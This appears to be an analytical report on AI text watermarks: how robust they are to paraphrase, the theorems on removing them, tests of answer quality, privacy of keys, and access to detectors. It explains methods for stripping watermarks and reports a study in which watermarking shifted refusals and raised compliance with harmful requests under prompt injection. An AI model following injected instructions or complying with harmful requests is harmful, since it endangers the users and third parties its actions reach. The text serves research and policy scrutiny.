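樊 reports that in OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, the detector found 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%. According to Rijo, OpenAI's target false positive rate was 1%.

These numbers are close to what the arithmetic predicts. If all the texts had the same average signal and their scores followed the normal curve, a detection rate of 92% would mean an average score 3.7 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. Rates of 66% and 17% correspond to 2.7 and 1.4, so the edits left about 73% and 37% of the signal. The formula gives 73% and 42% for a window of two tokens, and 66% and 32% for three. Any watermark with a similar window should lose about as much, so the steep drop is probably not specific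 to textGrain.

The match isn't enough to determine textGrain's actual window, because the signal could fall this fast even with a shorter one. Synonyms tend to replace words for which the model had several options, and those words provide most of the evidence.

Under the same assumptions, a text that keeps 37% of its signal would have to be about seven times as long, or roughly 3,000 tokens, to bring the detection rate back to 92%. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would find about 74% of the unedited 400-token texts and only 4% of those with a quarter of their words replaced.

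A detection rate after editing is hard to interpret unless someone also checks that the text kept its meaning. 樊 mentions no such check. Replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms may be harmless in a chatty email, but replacing "shall" with "may" in a contract changes its meaning. Luan and colleagues point out that there is no agreed formal definition of a meaning-preserving change, so researchers can only measure robustness by experiment.

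### Translation and mixed text

Translation replaces nearly every token, apart from some names and numbers, so hardly any window survives. Rijo writes that textGrain's signal mostly disappears when somebody rewords or translates the text. If the translator is a watermarked model, the translation carries that model's watermark instead.

Mixing marked and unmarked text is a milder problem. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic says its detector might miss mixed text, heavily rewritten text and very short passages. Adding human writing around a marked passage changes almost none of the passage's scores. It mainly adds noise, much of which a detector can avoid by searching for marked passages.

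If marked and human sentences alternate, each marked sentence also loses its first few scores, because their windows include tokens from the human sentence before it. With a three-token window and 20-token sentences, each marked sentence loses 15% of its scores.

### The argument over paraphrasing in 2023

Paraphrasing changes words, word order and sentence boundaries. In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether watermarks could survive it. Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that watermarks could not reliably do so. They found that repeated machine paraphrasing greatly reduced detection with only a slight loss of quality.

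They also gave a theoretical reason. Let $\alpha$ be the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags. Let $d$ be the distance between the paraphraser's texts and human texts, measured as the largest possible difference in probability that the two assign to any set of texts. Then

$$\Pr[\text{paraphrase flagged}] \le \alpha + d.$$

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, and the total variation distance between the paraphrases and human text is 5%, it can flag at most 6% of the paraphrases. If the paraphrases were statistically identical to human text, it could flag at most 1% of them.

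Kirchenbauer and colleagues disagreed in their follow-up study that year. They argued that real paraphrasers keep phrases from the original, so $d$ isn't small, and it grows with the length of the text as more of these phrases remain. After people had thoroughly paraphrased marked text, the detector still found the mark, but needed 800 tokens on average to do so at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

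The two positions are compatible. Under both, paraphrasing weakens the watermark signal, and a text that kept none of the original wording would escape detection. They differ on how much of the wording paraphrasers keep, which depends on the paraphraser. A 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about paraphrasing by the language models of 2026, which can reword a text more freely without losing its meaning.

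### Paraphrase tests in 2026

In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared nine watermarks on 500 texts from each of two collections. The table shows results for web texts continued by the small model OPT-1.3B, at a false positive rate of 1%. SemStamp, PMark and AliMark mark whole sentences instead of single tokens.

| Scheme | Unedited | Reworded sentence by sentence | Rewritten as a whole by GPT-3.5 |
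|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 36.8% | 3.4% |
| Stanford's fixed list of numbers | 99.6% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| SemStamp | 84.2% | 47.1% | 12.7% |
| PMark | 94.8% | 78.6% | 26.4% |
| AliMark | 99.2% | 69.6% | 36.0% |

All three token-level marks practically disappeared when GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, rewrote the whole text. Luan and colleagues found that paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme they tested.

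The fixed list of numbers has no context window, which seems to have helped it a little under the lighter rewording. But the order reversed on the newer model Qwen3-1.7B, with 2.0% for the fixed list and 15.4% for SynthID-Text.

The green-list result looks too low. A green list with a short window should survive light rewording at least as well as SynthID-Text, yet the rewording removed its watermark almost entirely. In the 2023 test by Zhao and colleagues, a green list with a one-token window survived ChatGPT's paraphrasing more than half the time, so the newer comparison may have used unfavourable settings for its green list.

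The 1% threshold is also unstable, because with 500 human texts it depends on the five that score highest. On book summaries written by Qwen3-1.7B, the SynthID-Text detector found 44.8% of unedited texts at the 1% threshold and 96.3% at the 5% threshold. A few unusual human texts can cause a gap that large. The detection results also don't include a score for how well the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

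The 3.4% figure for SynthID-Text doesn't apply directly to Gemini or Claude, which are much larger models and may have better detectors. But a better detector can't recover evidence that rewriting has destroyed, and Anthropic's warning about heavily rewritten text suggests its watermark has the same weakness.

### Marking sentences instead of tokens

Some researchers put the watermark in the meaning of each sentence, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and the software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It then picks a candidate whose embedding falls in a region set by the key.

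In SemStamp, the previous sentence determines which regions are favoured for the next one. This context window of one sentence has the same drawback as a window of tokens. If a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, the detector loses the mark in that sentence and probably in the following one. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed the number of sentences in most of the 500 texts they had it paraphrase. When they deleted 20% of the sentences and left the rest untouched, SemStamp's detection rate at a 5% false positive rate was around 50%, compared with 85–91% for complete texts.

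AliMark's key is a long sequence of secret bits divided into blocks of eight. It assigns the blocks to sentences in order, without using context. For each sentence, the model writes 64 candidates, and the software compares each candidate's embedding with eight secret directions. Each comparison gives a 1 or a 0, depending on which side of the direction's dividing plane the embedding lies. The software picks a candidate whose eight bits match the sentence's block, or the closest match if none does.

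If every bit were an independent coin toss, at least one of 64 candidates would match all eight bits 22% of the time and seven or more bits 90% of the time. Real candidates for the same sentence have similar meanings, so the matches are probably somewhat worse.

The detector extracts the bits from each sentence and finds the alignment with the secret sequence that has the lowest total penalty. An extra or missing sentence adds 8 to the penalty, and each wrong bit adds 1. If a paraphraser splits one sentence of a ten-sentence text, the extra sentence adds 8 and the altered halves perhaps a few more, while an unrelated ten-sentence text would have a penalty somewhat under 40. The detector also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in the middle, which makes 40 versions of a 20-sentence text, and uses the version that aligns best. It tries only one merge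 or split at a time, so heavier restructuring still hides part of the mark.

In the table, AliMark was detected after GPT-3.5's rewriting about ten times as often as SynthID-Text. On the book summaries by OPT-1.3B, AliMark's detection rate after the same kind of rewriting was 60.2%, and SynthID-Text's was zero. But even the best sentence-level watermark went undetected in between 40% and 71% of the rewritten texts across the two models and two collections.

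This robustness takes a lot of computation. With 64 candidates per sentence, a 400-token answer requires generating about 25,600 tokens. Serving software can process the shared prompt once for all candidates, but it still has to generate every candidate. Fewer candidates make the mark weaker, as these detection rates for the book summaries show (after rewriting by GPT-3.5, with a false positive rate of 5%):

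| Candidates per sentence | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 29.6% |
| 16 | 44.6% |
| 32 | 61.2% |
| 64 | 66.6% |

The user also has to wait for a whole sentence before seeing any of it. Li and colleagues found that marked and unmarked texts had similar perplexity. However, the first block of the key is the same for every answer, so the software always pushes the meaning of the opening sentence in the same direction. This could make a model's openings less varied across many users, though one user wouldn't notice it and perplexity wouldn't measure it.

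Xiang Li, who led the work on textGrain, told 樊 that two directions were promising, basing watermarks on meaning and combining a watermark with the statistical patterns of AI prose. Li said both still faced considerable technical problems.

### The argument that no watermark can survive

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that better designs can't solve the problem. They call a watermark strong if nobody without the key can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks under two main premises:

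- The editor can judge how good an answer is as a response to the prompt.
- The editor can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality.

The proof also requires that a long series of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

An editor who accepts only harmless changes then moves from one good answer to another. After enough steps, the current answer hardly depends on the first one, and since only the first one depended on the key, the final answer is almost independent of the key as well. The inequality from the 2023 dispute applies again, with $d$ as the remaining distance from a text unrelated to the key. A detector can catch such answers more often only if it also flags more unmarked text.

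This argument applies however the mark works, whether it is at the sentence or token level and whether the detector is secret or public. The editor can also be weaker than the model that wrote the text, because recognising a good essay is easier than writing one. Zhang and colleagues tried the approach on three text watermarks, including a green list and the Stanford scheme, and report that it removed all of them with minor loss of quality.

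The proof's premises are less likely to hold for some kinds of text. In a rhymed poem, changing the last word of a line breaks the rhyme, so the editor may have to change two lines at once to keep the poem good. If no path of small changes connects the good versions, the proof doesn't apply. But such texts often have little entropy, so their watermark is weak even before editing.

Losses in quality too small for the editor to notice can also add up. If each edit lowers the quality by 0.1%, 500 edits in a row could lower it by 39%. An editor who compares each version with the original can prevent this, but then has less freedom to depart from the original.

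The theorem is also limited to the text's quality and doesn't cover its meaning. The judge in the proof compares the answer with the prompt, so the final text can be a different good answer. This would suit a student who needs any decent essay on *Hamlet*, but not someone who wants to pass on a particular argument, because the argument may have changed.

### Proofs that removal must cost quality

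Christ, Gunn and colleagues reach the opposite result in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. They prove that an attacker who knows too little about what good text looks like can't remove their mark without ruining the quality. Their attacker has all of the model's weights and edits the model rather than a finished text, so a mark in the sampling software would be useless.

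The mark is instead in the last layer, which adds a fixed number, called a bias, to the logit of each token. Christ and colleagues change each bias by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. This resembles a fixed green list, except that each token has its own bonus or penalty. The detector adds up these amounts over the distinct tokens in a text. Tokens with a bonus appear more often, so marked text tends to have a higher total.

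The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with one dimension per token. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the mark moves this point by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The attacker could undo the mark by moving the point back the same distance, but doesn't know the direction. If the attacker picks a random direction, only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the movement helps undo the mark. The attacker therefore has to move the point about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the mark did, apart from a logarithmic factor, or about 224 times as far with 50,000 tokens. Christ and colleagues measure the loss of quality by the distance from the original biases, so a model changed this much counts as bad.

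The proof depends on the attacker's ignorance. It assumes that an attacker who knows the marked biases considers the original biases equally likely to lie in any direction from them. But an attacker who knows how often words normally occur already has some idea which tokens have become too common. Christ and colleagues accept that some limit on the attacker's knowledge is unavoidable, because an attacker who knew enough could train an unmarked model and ignore the marked one.

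To show that the mark also remains detectable in text, they further assume that the attacker changes only the biases of the last layer. The text must have enough distinct tokens and entropy. They argue informally that changing other weights wouldn't help the attacker, but leave the proof to future work.

Christ and colleagues had OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B write stories, essays and code in answers of about 300 tokens. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 or more, the detector found at least 80% of the smaller model's answers. They then imitated an attacker by adding more random noise to the larger model's biases, and had a Mistral model grade the text's quality from 0 to 100. Text without a watermark scored about 60.

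With noise as strong as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong as the mark and $\varepsilon = 1$, quality fell to zero, but the detector still found the mark in at least half of the answers. With noise five times as strong as the mark, quality was close to zero for $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 or more. Detection failed there mostly because the answers were so repetitive that they contained fewer than 20 distinct tokens.

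The experiment supports the theorem but tests it only against random noise, which is about the least informed change an attacker could make to a model. The guarantee is also weak at practical lengths. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 100 distinct tokens, which is more than most of the answers had, the proof still allows the detector to miss 44% of marked texts.

Further training is a more informed attack because it uses examples of good text. OpenStamp, the green list built into a model's final layer, became weaker after such training. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) tested a mark for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and use only a few for each token. The mark is a preference for green tokens, trained into a few secret experts. One Qwen model had three marked experts among 1,020 candidates. The detector runs a suspicious text through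 the marked model to find where those experts would have been active, then looks for extra green tokens there.

Across eight models, this detector found an average of 92.5% of marked texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The mark lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 0.4% and raised perplexity by 14%. After 1,000 steps of further training, the detection rate was still between 60.4% and 65.5%. After an attacker distilled the model into one without experts, the rate was between 79.2% and 81.1%.

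These results are better than those of earlier weight-based marks, but they also show that ordinary training gradually removes the mark. Te Lintelo and colleagues conclude that an attacker must either do more training or accept a less useful model. That is a much weaker barrier than the theorem's, where even a huge change in a random direction fails to remove the mark.

### Which premises hold when good unmarked models are free

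The two theoretical results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can recognise good text, while Christ and colleagues assume one who can't tell the original model from many slightly worse ones. The first attacker edits text and the second edits the model, so a proof that nobody can remove the watermark from a model doesn't rule out removing it from text the model has already produced.

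Both of Zhang and colleagues' premises now seem realistic for ordinary prose. Freely available models can compare the quality of two essays and reword a paragraph without spoiling it. The premise about judging quality is weakest for specialised work, such as a long mathematical proof, where an unnoticed mistake can make the whole text worthless. But someone who only wants to reword a proof just has to check that the new version makes the same argument, not that the argument is correct.

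It has become much harder to assume that an attacker doesn't know what good text looks like, because anyone can download strong unwatermarked models that contain detailed information about it. If one of these models is as good as the watermarked one for the task, an attacker can use it to write the text from the start and has no reason to remove a watermark.

The assumption is more plausible when the marked model is clearly better than any unmarked one. Even then, a watermark in the tokens protects only the wording, and a weaker model can often restate an argument that it could not have found itself. The restated version would have new tokens in nearly every position. Sentence-level marks would survive this more often, but they require the extra computation described above.

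Keeping the detector private helps against people who edit a text only lightly. Xiang Li told 樊 that an open detector would let them revise and test a text until the mark was gone, and that this was a reason for OpenAI to restrict access. A private detector helps much less against a thorough rewrite, which removes most of the evidence even if the writer can't test the result. Li thinks textGrain is currently useful in practice mainly for catching people who paste AI text unchanged.

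Other ways to trace a text's origin fail in different circumstances. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) distinguishes watermarks from four other approaches: structural marks, metadata, logging and detectors that need no mark. Metadata is easily lost, but as 樊 notes, it can stay in a file even if someone rewrites the text. A provider that logs its answers can in principle search them for one with the same meaning as a given text, even if someone has reworded it. But the provider has to store what its users generate, whereas with a watermark it needs to keep only the key.

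## Do watermarks make answers worse or less safe, and who can check?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all report that watermarking doesn't noticeably harm their models' answers, and Google has published the most evidence. Anthropic saw no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests, but published no figures. OpenAI ran its Astra model with the watermark on several benchmarks and found no meaningful loss of performance, 樊 reports.

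### Ratings from Gemini users

Google used a watermarked model to answer part of Gemini's traffic and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked answers. Across about 20 million responses, users noticed no difference in quality or usefulness, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*. In a separate study by Dathathri and colleagues, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality either.

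An experiment with 20 million responses can detect a tiny change in the average. Suppose that half the responses were watermarked and that users gave a thumbs-up to 1% of all responses. By chance, the rates for the two halves would typically differ by only about 0.005 percentage points, so a drop from 1% to 0.98% would be detectable. But a larger effect on a small share of responses may barely change the average. If 5% of the responses contained code and their thumbs-up rate fell by a tenth, the overall rate would drop only to 0.995%, which could easily be chance. Effects in opposite directions also cancel out in the average.

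Ratings also depend on what users notice. Someone who misses a wrong date may still give a thumbs-up, and someone who sees only one answer can't tell that other users got nearly the same one.

Nemecek and colleagues add that Google itself ran the comparison, published only aggregate results, and tested only the setting that preserves the model's probabilities on average. Theory already predicts equal quality for that setting, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. It provides no evidence about SynthID-Text's distorting setting.

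### Marked and unmarked answers from open models

Users can't turn off the watermark in Gemini or Claude, so outsiders can't repeat Google's experiment on those models. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, again in the non-distorting setting.

They asked each model 500 open-ended questions. For each question, they generated a marked and an unmarked answer from the same random seed (the number that starts the random number generator), then a second unmarked answer from a new seed. The two unmarked answers show how much ordinary sampling varies. They also had the models solve 364 programming problems, with ten programs per problem. Before the test, they decided what would count as no difference:

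- a change in perplexity of at most 5%
- a win rate for marked answers between 45% and 55% when another model compared them blind with unmarked ones
- a change of at most five percentage points in the share of programs that passed their tests

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
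| Win rate of marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked programs that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that marked code outscores unmarked code | 55% | 57% |

The detection rates for prose are measured at a 1% false positive rate. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than a new random seed, and the judging model's comparisons usually ended in a tie. On code, Gemma did equally well with and without the watermark. Llama's pass rate fell by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero and extends slightly past the five-point limit.

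That loss is surprising, because this setting should leave the pass rate unchanged when averaged over keys. But Nemecek and colleagues appear to have used a single set of keys, so the loss may be specific to that set. Code often repeats short sequences, so a key that happens to favour a poor choice after a common sequence can damage many programs at once. Testing several sets of keys would show whether the loss depends on the keys. Comparing two seeds can't show this, because both of those runs are unmarked.

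Nemecek and colleagues also cite an earlier study of code in which a distorting watermark on every token lowered the share of working programs. Marking only the uncertain tokens largely restored that share. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where code or a fact has to be exact. This could mean that Claude's software switches the mark off below some level of entropy, or only that the mark has no effect when one token is nearly certain. Anthropic hasn't published the settings needed to tell which is true.

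Detecting the watermark in code was hardly more accurate than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, and most of the others were short. A watermark that leaves a program unchanged can't harm the user, but the provider then has more difficulty meeting its legal duty to make AI output detectable.

### How one key can shift refusals

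A small change in probability matters little when a model is choosing between "grey" and "overcast". It matters more when the model is choosing whether to refuse. Suppose that a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 95% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time. The watermark changes the chance of "Sure" according to which word the key favours:

| Watermark | Key favours "Sure" | Key treats both alike | Key favours "Sorry" | Average over keys |
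|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, one layer, two candidates | 9.8% | 5% | 0.3% | 5% |
| SynthID-Text, one layer, three candidates | 14.3% | 5% | under 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Green list, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 | 28% | 5% | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Half of all keys treat the two words alike, and a quarter favour each word. With two candidates, the probability of "Sure" averaged over all keys stays at 5%, as the proof shows. With three candidates or a green list, "Sure" gains more under a favourable key than it loses under an unfavourable one, so the average rises. Adding layers can change the probability further under a single key. In a three-layer tournament with two candidates, the one key in 64 that favours "Sure" in every layer raises its probability to 34%.

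In practice, the provider uses one key for many requests, so the key's combined effect on them matters. In the middle of an answer, favourable and unfavourable values tend to even out. But the first token often has the same context window in every reply, so a key that favours "Sure" there can favour it for every request. The model could then refuse less often overall, even though the watermark is distortion-free, while another key could make it more cautious.

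### What Lasso Security found

In September 2026, the press discussed whether watermarks weaken safety training. Hale (2026) wrote in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* that research showed watermarking could make a model less secure. That research was *The Provenance Tax*, by Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI systems. The study tested the non-distorting setting of SynthID-Text on six models.

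The study found that the watermark changed both the models' refusals and the tools AI agents called. A changed refusal matters more in an agent, because the agent can carry out a harmful request as well as answer it. The effect depended on the model and the key, and opposite changes could cancel out in the average. A distortion-free watermark with a fixed key could well show the same pattern.

The differences were larger under prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to manipulate the model with malicious instructions, for example in a web page it reads. In *Watermarking IA*, Blanco (2026) reports that churn, the share of cases in which the marked and unmarked runs behave differently, rose from 6.0% to 23.5% for the open model Gemma-3-27B. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

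Churn alone doesn't show that the watermark is responsible, because two ordinary runs can also differ. If a model complies with a request with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

This is about 6% when $p$ is 3%, and 23.5% when $p$ is about 14%. If prompt injection raised the chance of compliance from 3% to 14%, churn would rise this much even without a watermark.

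Lasso Security reports that on some models the watermark caused more churn than a change in temperature did. Comparing the watermark with a change of seed would be a stronger test. If the runs at two temperatures share a seed, most of their random draws lead to the same tokens, so they can differ less than two ordinary runs with different seeds.

A rise of 12.5 points in compliance is harder to explain by chance, but how strong this evidence is depends on the number of prompts. With a baseline compliance rate of 14%, two unmarked runs would typically differ by about 3.5 points with 200 prompts and by about 8 points with 40. The rise is also the largest of several results, so it is more likely to be partly due to chance. A shift that persisted over many seeds with one key and changed when the key changed would be stronger evidence.

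The study therefore gives providers a good reason to test refusals with the watermark on, but it doesn't show that watermarks generally make models less safe. Nová, in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, likewise cautions that a marked model isn't automatically less safe. A provider could run its refusal tests with many keys and reject any key that lowers the refusal rate. It could also leave the first few tokens of each answer unmarked, which would weaken detection only slightly. A separate streaming classifier would still check the answer in either case.

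### What outsiders can test

Anthropic's watermark announcement in August 2026 led some users to cancel their subscriptions. Critics said the watermark would ruin code, identify users, be trivial to remove or be impossible to remove. Nemecek and colleagues sort such objections, and the companies' assurances, by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can test some claims with public tools, others require the company's cooperation, and some require auditors or standards that don't yet exist.

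| Claim | Who could settle it | Evidence needed | State in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Anyone | The text and the token count | Holds for Claude so far |
| The method doesn't lower quality | Anyone with an open model | Marked and unmarked answers | Little or no loss in the tests above |
| Claude or Gemini writes as well with the mark as without it | The company | Marked and unmarked answers from the same model | Only the companies' own tests |
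| The mark survives light editing but not a rewrite | Anyone for the method, the company for its product | Edited texts and access to the detector | Consistent with research on open models |
| The mark can't identify a user | An independent auditor | Records of how the company assigns keys | Unverified |

Evidence about the published method isn't conclusive about a company's own version, which may use a different strength, keys and thresholds. The check for hidden characters is the only one listed that outsiders can run on the deployed system.

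A tool on GitHub that claimed to remove Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Without access to Anthropic's detector, users can't tell whether such a tool removes the watermark or only makes the text worse.

OpenAI has made the watermark optional in its API, which partly closes the gap. A customer can request answers from the same model with the mark on and off, which Nemecek and colleagues could not do with Gemini or Claude. The two sets don't need matching seeds if they are large enough. A tester would need roughly 4,200 independent programs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point fall from a pass rate of about 60%. The result would apply only to the selected models and the keys in use at the time.

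### Could the key identify a customer?

SynthID-Text carries no message, but a company could still trace its text to a customer by giving each one a different key. It would run the detector with every key and see which one matched. The detector would need about 276 more tokens to pick out one customer in a million, if each token provides 0.05 nats of evidence. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains any information about users.

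Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test can distinguish a shared key from separate keys. That seems too strong. Two customers could send the same prompts many times and compare which words become more common after the same context window. If "warm" is unusually common after one phrase and rare after another in both accounts, the accounts probably share a key, because separate keys would produce unrelated patterns.

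Such a test would require many similar prompts, which was a problem for the ETH Zurich group that ran the black-box tests described earlier. SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* explains that the Gemini app, which carried the mark, was unsuited to thousands of similar queries. The comparison would be more practical with Claude, whose API output now carries the mark. But it could only show that the accounts tested share a key. To establish that the company never gives anyone a separate key, an auditor would have to inspect the key records.

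### Who can use the text detectors

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Anthropic says that regulators, law enforcement agencies, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access. The detector is also open to selected companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

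OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case, Rijo reports. The detector doesn't reveal prompts or conversations.

Google has published detection code that developers can use with their own keys. It classifies text as watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain. But checking Gemini's text with this code requires Google's keys, and in September 2026 Nemecek and colleagues knew of no public tool that could test for any deployed text watermark.

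OpenAI says it set this restriction because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. It also describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and says that views on their responsible use are still developing. It has been more open with images and audio. Anyone can upload a file to the tool introduced in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). If the tool finds no mark, it reports no conclusion about the file's origin.

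An update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) says that its teams had given priority to audiovisual content. By then OpenAI had built a text watermark but not released it. Nemecek and colleagues recount two of its concerns, that even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations at scale, and that detection would burden non-native speakers more because they rely more on AI for help with writing.

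Watermark detectors don't judge style, so research showing that style-based AI detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often doesn't directly apply to them. But a correct detection can still hurt someone who used the model only to polish their English. Nemecek and colleagues also cite tests in 11 languages that found differences in both quality and detectability, but no provider had published results by language.

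Limited access to detectors can put an accused person at a disadvantage. A university can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but individual students who want to challenge its result aren't on the list of eligible groups. The provider also calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and would have to handle any dispute about its accuracy.

Regulators, too, need to know a detector's error rates as well as have access to it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, suggested to Axios that watermarks could help them measure how much of the content on a platform comes from AI. Some detections can be wrong, because regulators can correct the estimate if they know the error rates. Suppose a detector flags 9% of posts and has a false positive rate of 1%. If it finds 80% of marked posts, about 10% of all posts are marked. If it finds only 40%, perhaps because the posts are short, about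 21% are.

Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release marked and unmarked outputs, offer a detector that reports a score, and disclose their settings, including any entropy threshold. They argue that publishing the settings wouldn't help people remove the mark, since successful removal methods don't use them. They also call for accredited auditors, a shared test protocol and a common way to query each provider's detector, so that someone with a text of unknown origin could check it for several watermarks. Providers would not have to share their keys. If the voluntary Code proves inadequate, Article 50(7) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to set binding common rules on marking and detection.
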